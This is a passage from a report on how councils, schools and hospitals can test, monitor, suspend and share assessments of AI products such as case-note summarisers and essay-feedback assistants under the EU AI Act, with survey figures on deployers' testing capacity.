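| The provider changes the foundation model | Every earlier test result | Run a small repeat test before accepting the change |
| The provider adds a feature | The legal class, for example if the product now rates people | Keep the feature off until someone has checked it |
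| Staff find a new use | The product's purpose and the deployer's legal role | Stop that use until someone has compared it with the provider's material |
| A serious error or near miss occurs | The scores for severity and noticing | Suspend that use and look for similar errors |
| The organisation gets different cases, such as more families who need interpreters | The error rate | Test the product on the new cases |
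| The law or official guidance changes | The correct label | Repeat the legal check |

The Commission has to review the Annex III list every year and can add or remove uses. The AI Office also has to publish its decisions against providers and name the companies. Someone should check for changes to the list and new decisions at least once a year.

Providers don't always announce a change of model, so the council can keep ten invented files and run them through the summariser every month. If all ten summaries suddenly become shorter or follow a different layout, the provider has probably changed something, but small differences are weak evidence of a change.

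Organisations should log incidents with a low-risk product even though the Act doesn't require its provider to report them. According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, the Commission has drafted guidance on what counts as a serious incident with a high-risk system and how to judge whether the AI caused it. A council could use those definitions in its own log, but should also record near misses, which show whether staff are catching errors in time.

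New evidence can lower a rating too. If the provider removes the feature that rated families' needs, or a year of checks finds that staff catch nearly every error, the council should reduce the safeguards that are no longer needed. Otherwise staff may stop taking high ratings seriously.

### A repeat test and a limit for suspension

After the model changes, the council can score 30 of the new version's summaries, using randomly chosen files that weren't in the earlier test. Retesting only the files that the old version got wrong would make almost any new version look better, because it would miss new mistakes on files the old version got right.

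A test of this size is likely to catch only frequent errors. If the new version makes a harmful error in 5% of summaries, the test has a 79% chance of finding at least one. If the rate is 1%, the chance is only 26%. The council therefore also needs regular checks while the product is in use.

For example, it could check 40 random summaries a month and suspend the product if the latest 120 checked contain four or more harmful errors. At 20 minutes each, the checks take about 13 hours a month, plus some time for a second person to confirm suspected errors.

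| True rate of harmful errors | Chance of finding four or more in 120 summaries |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 3% | 49% |
| 5% | 86% |

If the checkers catch only 60% of the errors, a true rate of 5% looks like 3%, and the chance of suspension falls from 86% to 49%. A lower limit would suspend more bad versions, but also more good ones. Even with the limit at four, a product with a 1% error rate has at least a 13% chance of a needless suspension over a year. Like the pass mark, the limit should be in the plan before the checks begin.

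Some errors should lead to action the first time they happen. If a summary leaves out a known danger to a child and a social worker acts on it, the council should suspend the product for child protection work that day. It can keep using the product for less sensitive files while it investigates. The contract should already give the council the right to make this kind of partial suspension.

Before lifting a suspension, the council should repeat the full test of 300 summaries, with new files and the original pass mark. The small repeat test is not strict enough, because a version with a 5% error rate has a 21% chance of getting through 30 summaries without a harmful error. If the provider tries three fixes and none changes the error rate, the chance that at least one version passes the small test is about 52%.

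### Keeping the service running

Suspending a product is much easier if staff can do the work without it. If a council produces 40,000 summaries a year, or about 770 a week, and each saves 15 minutes, a suspension adds roughly 190 hours of reading a week. That is about five full-time jobs, and few councils could find that many people at short notice.

The fallback plan should therefore rank the work by priority. Social workers could read the full file before child protection visits, read only the past year's notes and the main assessments before routine ones, and postpone reviews that can safely wait. A hospital without its note-writer might book fewer patients per clinic, so that doctors have time to type their notes. The school can adapt most easily, because teachers can comment on fewer drafts for a few weeks.

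A second AI product can serve as a backup, but only if it doesn't share the first one's fault. Two summarisers that run on the same foundation model may both get worse when the model changes. Staff should also work without the product for a day every few months, to check that they still know how and can still open the original notes.

The council also has to deal with the summaries already in its files. Suppose it discovers a fault two weeks after an update. By then the product has produced about 1,540 summaries, and if 5% contain a harmful error, about 77 could still mislead someone. If every summary carries a date and a version number, the council can mark all 1,540 as unreliable that same day. Staff can then recheck them against the original notes, starting with the summaries that social workers used to decide whether a child was safe.

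## Who should do the checking when deployers are small

The full test and the monthly checks described earlier would take a council about 360 hours in the summariser's first year, or nearly ten weeks of one person's time. A large council might manage that for its riskiest product, but a primary school, where the person who buys the software may also teach a class, couldn't.

A fair criticism of re-rating is that the provider should have to show that the product is safe, because it built the product, knows most about it and makes money from it. Asking a primary school to do this moves the work from a company with engineers to an organisation that has none. The schools with the fewest staff would also check the least, so their pupils would face the most risk.

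### How much capacity deployers have

The best figures come from the 2023 survey of American hospitals mentioned earlier, which Paige Nong and colleagues analysed. About 65% of the 2,425 hospitals surveyed used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that better-funded hospitals that built their own models tested more often. Nong warned that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", which may have been designed for very different patients.

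US government figures from the same survey and its 2024 successor show which hospitals tested all or most of their predictive models. They appear in ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*:

| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a hospital group | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
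| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% |

Belonging to a group made more difference to accuracy testing than size did. In 2024 large hospitals were 9 points ahead of small ones, while group members were 35 points ahead of independent hospitals, up from 22 points a year earlier. Part of the reason may be that hospitals could count tests on data from their whole group, so one test could cover every member. This suggests that sharing tests works, but some of these hospitals may never have tried a model on their own patients. Groups also tend to differ from independent hospitals in other ways, such as their record systems, so membership may not explain the whole gap. The figures for independent hospitals are also rough, because only about 170 of those that answered in 2024 used predictive AI.

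Generative AI, which includes the hospital's note-writer, has spread much faster. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of 2,203 hospitals used it in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Of those, 85% had models from companies other than their record-system supplier. Small, remote "critical access" hospitals were about as likely to use generative AI as other hospitals, once the researchers adjusted for differences such as group membership. The study did not measure testing, but it warns that such rapid adoption probably makes good governance harder.

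English councils report similar problems. In the Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025), 104 councils, a third of the total, answered questions about AI. Only 21% thought their workforce was ready for it. Of the 67 that were buying AI from suppliers, 58% said that not knowing how to evaluate products was a moderate or great barrier. Only 27% of all respondents required suppliers to declare whether they used AI. The figures for all councils may be worse, because district councils, which are mostly small, were the least likely to reply.

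Councils seem to lack staff skills and time more than they lack information from suppliers. When the Local Government Association asked councils about their biggest barriers to using AI, 56% chose a lack of staff capabilities and 52% a lack of staff time, but only 11% chose a lack of openness from suppliers. More evidence from suppliers won't help much if nobody at the council can assess it. The 11% figure may understate the problem, though, because a council that has never asked for test results may not know how hard they are to get.

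There was little sign of improvement by 2026. In April that year, 60 councils told government officials that their staff lacked the skills to buy, use and govern AI, and that the official guidance was fragmented and too general (MHCLG Digital, *From engagement to delivery*, 2026). *AI in Local Government* (Fenning, 2026), based on 101 case studies and interviews with 35 people, found that councils' few AI specialists were unevenly spread and increasingly stretched.

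Not every small council is weak, though. Blaha, Shorr and colleagues (2025) scored 208 UK councils in *AI Readiness of UK Local Authorities 2025*. Larger councils generally did better, but several small ones did far better than expected, and leadership and clear strategy seemed to matter more than size. Because the scores came mainly from public documents, they may partly reflect how well a council writes strategies rather than how well it can test a product.

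None of the council research measured how many councils test their products, and none of these surveys covers schools. But the objection seems right about most small deployers. They can shift the checking to others in four main ways, each of which still leaves them something to do.

### Stricter duties on providers

Having the provider do more of the checking saves money. Suppose a thorough test costs £60,000 and the provider has 200 customers. Even if the provider passes on the whole cost, each customer pays £300. A school that spends 40 hours on its own check, at £30 an hour, pays £1,200 and learns less. The provider can also fix the faults it finds, which a school can't do.

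If the provider does the checking, it will be testing a product it wants to sell, so buyers would depend on a regulator to catch misleading results. Even when the EU's postponed high-risk duties start, a provider can avoid them by wrongly labelling its product low-risk, so stricter duties only work if somebody checks the labels. A regulator could examine 50 randomly chosen "not high-risk" products a year, though it might need wider powers to do so. This would give buyers the first real estimate of how many labels are wrong. If a fifth were wrong, the regulator would find about ten in its sample.

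No provider can fully test how each deployer will use its product. The maker of the essay-feedback assistant doesn't know whether teachers at a particular school look at the assistant's reports when they set grades, and the maker of a summarising tool doesn't know whether social workers at a particular council have time to check its summaries.

### One assessment for many buyers

Suppose 200 schools want the same essay-feedback assistant. If each spends 40 hours checking it, they spend 8,000 hours in total. If one team spends 300 hours on a shared assessment and each school adds 4 hours of local checks, the total is 1,100 hours, a saving of 86%. These numbers are invented, and the saving depends on how much the schools have in common:

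| Situation | Separate checks | Shared assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 200 schools, one product | 8,000 hours | 1,100 hours |
| The same, but local checks take 20 hours per school | 8,000 hours | 4,300 hours |
| 200 schools spread over ten products | 8,000 hours | 3,800 hours |
| Eight schools, one product | 320 hours | 332 hours |

With the original figures, sharing starts to save time at nine schools, so a group doesn't have to be national.

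A shared assessment can also be more reliable. Suppose half of the assessment time goes on scoring the product's answers, and two scorers each spend 20 minutes on every answer. A school working alone could score 30 answers, and if it found no harmful errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 10%. A shared team could score 225 answers, and finding no harmful errors in those would lower the upper limit to 1.3%. If every school then scored three answers from its own pupils and sent in the results, the group would have another 600. If those also contained no harmful errors, the upper limit on the average rate would fall to 0.5%, although the rate at any one school could be much higher.

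At £30 an hour, the shared part costs £9,000, or £45 per school. But each school has a reason to wait for the others to pay, since it can read the result for free afterwards. A subscription or public money would solve this. Nong and colleagues also favour public financial incentives and technical support for hospitals that can't evaluate their models.

In England, the government is funding the Local Government Association to write standard assessment templates that combine data protection, equality and other requirements, according to MHCLG Digital. The templates should save councils paperwork, but they don't show how often a product makes mistakes. The government team behind the funding is also building Local Transcribe, a transcription and summarising product for councils. Councils might therefore use a government-funded template to assess a government product, which is one reason to have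 someone else test it.

Shared schemes can also fail by relying on what suppliers say, as the NHS registry of AI note-writers and the GovAI Coalition's fact sheets do. Ontario's purchasing agency tested note-writers itself but gave accuracy little weight. A national buyer's mistake affects everyone who relies on its assessment, not just the pupils of one school. Shared schemes should therefore publish their test cases and results so that members who doubt an assessment can repeat some of the tests.

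England is merging many of its councils, and Fenning suggests that the new, larger ones may be able to employ more specialists. That may make some of the checking easier, but it won't help a primary school unless its council or school group offers it checking as a service.

### Independent testers and certificates

A group of schools could hire an outside tester, but a good one may be hard to find. The UK government wants to develop a market of firms that check AI systems for others. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published by the UK's technology department, DSIT, valued the whole AI assurance market at just over £1 billion but acknowledged that the quality of its services was unclear. Some organisations offered certificates in AI assurance skills, but none was accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The roadmap also reported that companies under assessment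 may refuse to share information for commercial reasons, so an outside tester could have the same trouble getting information that schools and councils already have.

Most of the plan is about the people who do the checking. It provides for a code of ethics, a skills framework and eventually professional certification, plus an £11 million innovation fund. Certifying AI products is outside its scope, so even if the plan succeeds, a school won't be able to look for a certified essay assistant. A year later the code and the skills framework were still in progress and the field had no professional body, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), an event notice from the technology industry's trade association.

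UKAS is developing accreditation for organisations that issue certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how a company manages its AI work. Accreditation could give buyers more confidence in the certificates, but a well-managed company can still sell a summariser that leaves out injuries.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance in 2025, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. A voluntary certificate for hospitals followed in June 2026. It covers a hospital's governance, data management, monitoring, staff training and efforts to reduce risk and bias, but it doesn't validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A certified hospital has therefore shown that it has a process for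 checking AI. Small hospitals often lack such a process, and certification doesn't give them the staff to run one.

Joint Commission leaders say the certification scheme suits small rural clinics as well as big hospital groups (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* confirms that critical access hospitals can apply, and CHAI has published playbooks that closely match the certificate. But the first health network to earn it was New Jersey's largest, according to Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH becomes first health system to earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026). One early example doesn't prove that small hospitals will stay away. The number that apply over the next year or two will be better evidence.

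Some of these schemes are more independent than others. CHAI has nearly 3,000 member organisations, including hospital groups and patient organisations but also technology companies whose products hospitals may need to check. In the UK, techUK leads the industry advisory group for the government's plan. It makes sense to consult companies because they know things that outsiders don't, but they also benefit from easy standards. Similarly, when a provider pays for a test of its own product, the tester may lose customers if it fails too many products. If the buyers pay jointly, the tester has more reason to find faults.

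Outside certification can also be slow. One scheme for certifying cybersecurity products takes six months to a year on average, according to the UK government's plan. An AI provider might change its foundation model twice in that time, so the certificate could describe a version that nobody uses any more.

### Public registers of products and incidents

A small deployer can read a register with almost no effort, but somebody has to fill it in. In the UK, public bodies use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to publish records of the software they use in decisions and how it works. Central government departments have to publish records, while other public bodies, including councils, are only encouraged to, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance. Some records are exempt, for instance where publishing them would harm someone's commercial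 interests.

The register has grown but is clearly incomplete. It held 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). A later article on the OECD's AI site, *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, counts 125 and reports that departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool they had identified by March. The target excluded the public bodies attached to those departments. The Australian research centre ADM+S reports in *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI* that many high-risk systems identified by British campaign groups are still missing. The share of systems covered by the 125 records is unknown because there is no count of all those in use.

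Taxpayers fund the register, and the bodies that use the software write the records, so the writers are independent of the provider but not of the decision to buy. In the EU's database, by contrast, providers write the entries for exempt products. Neither kind of entry shows how often a product fails. A small council can still use a record to find out who else uses a product and whom to ring. A more useful register would list local test results by product and version, but many buyers would first need contracts that let them share the results.

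A small hospital can learn from an incident register about a fault that a larger one has already found. In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Like a provider's own incident log, the network will miss errors that nobody notices.

### The case for less checking

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment mostly gave people more time to comply without fixing this. Asking buyers to check as well could make the problem worse. If a provider, a regulator and a purchasing group have all examined an essay assistant, the 200th school to examine it will probably find nothing new.

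Delay can waste more staff time than the checks take. Suppose that, in each of the 200 schools, the assistant would save ten teachers an hour a week each. If checking delays it by ten weeks, the schools lose 20,000 hours of teachers' time, two and a half times the 8,000 hours they would spend on separate checks. Fenning found signs of significant time savings from AI note-taking and transcription, where staff can easily review the output, but little solid data on the effects of AI in councils overall.

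This is a good argument against requiring every school to do a full review or relying on a shared assessor with a long queue, but it is weaker for products that can do serious harm. The estimate of 20,000 hours also depends on the assistant working as promised and on teachers not spending the saved hour correcting it. A school can avoid most of the delay by using the assistant for ungraded drafts after a half-day check, while the shared assessment continues. A council that wants summaries for child protection visits should wait, because saving an hour doesn't justify the risk of missing an injury.

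When lawmakers ease providers' duties, as the EU did with its postponement, buyers have more work to do. If lawmakers also tell small buyers not to worry, more unchecked products will reach pupils and patients unless a shared body does the checking.

### The checks that can't be shared

A group can read the provider's legal reasoning, negotiate the contract, run a large test and repeat it after each update. It can't know what happens in each school. The four hours of local work in the earlier example might look like this:

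| Local check | Why the group can't do it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compare how teachers use the product with the use the group assessed | Only the school knows whether the comments influence grades | 1 hour |
| Check the settings and any connected software | A link to the school's grade calculator could change the legal class | 30 minutes |
| Have two people score three answers to local pupils' work | The pupils may write differently from those in the shared test | 2 hours |
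| Decide who reviews the output and when | This depends on the school's staff and timetable | 30 minutes |

Three answers are too few to give a useful estimate of the error rate, but they can reveal an obvious problem, such as useless comments for pupils who are still learning English. The school also remains legally responsible. The group can draft a data protection assessment, but the school has to adapt it to its own use of the product and keep it up to date, which may take more than the four hours.

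Sharing helps less with a product like the council's summariser. The council would still need to try it on its own files, which takes 20 hours for a first batch of 30 summaries, and the monthly checks would still take 160 hours a year. The shared test would cut the council's first-year work from about 360 hours to 180, compared with a cut from 40 hours to 4 for the school. A small council that can't spare 180 hours should probably not use such a product for decisions about people's safety, however good the shared results are.

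A school with no group to join could look for eight others that want the same product. Until it finds them, it can limit the assistant to commenting on drafts, where a bad answer annoys a pupil but the teacher can correct it the next day.
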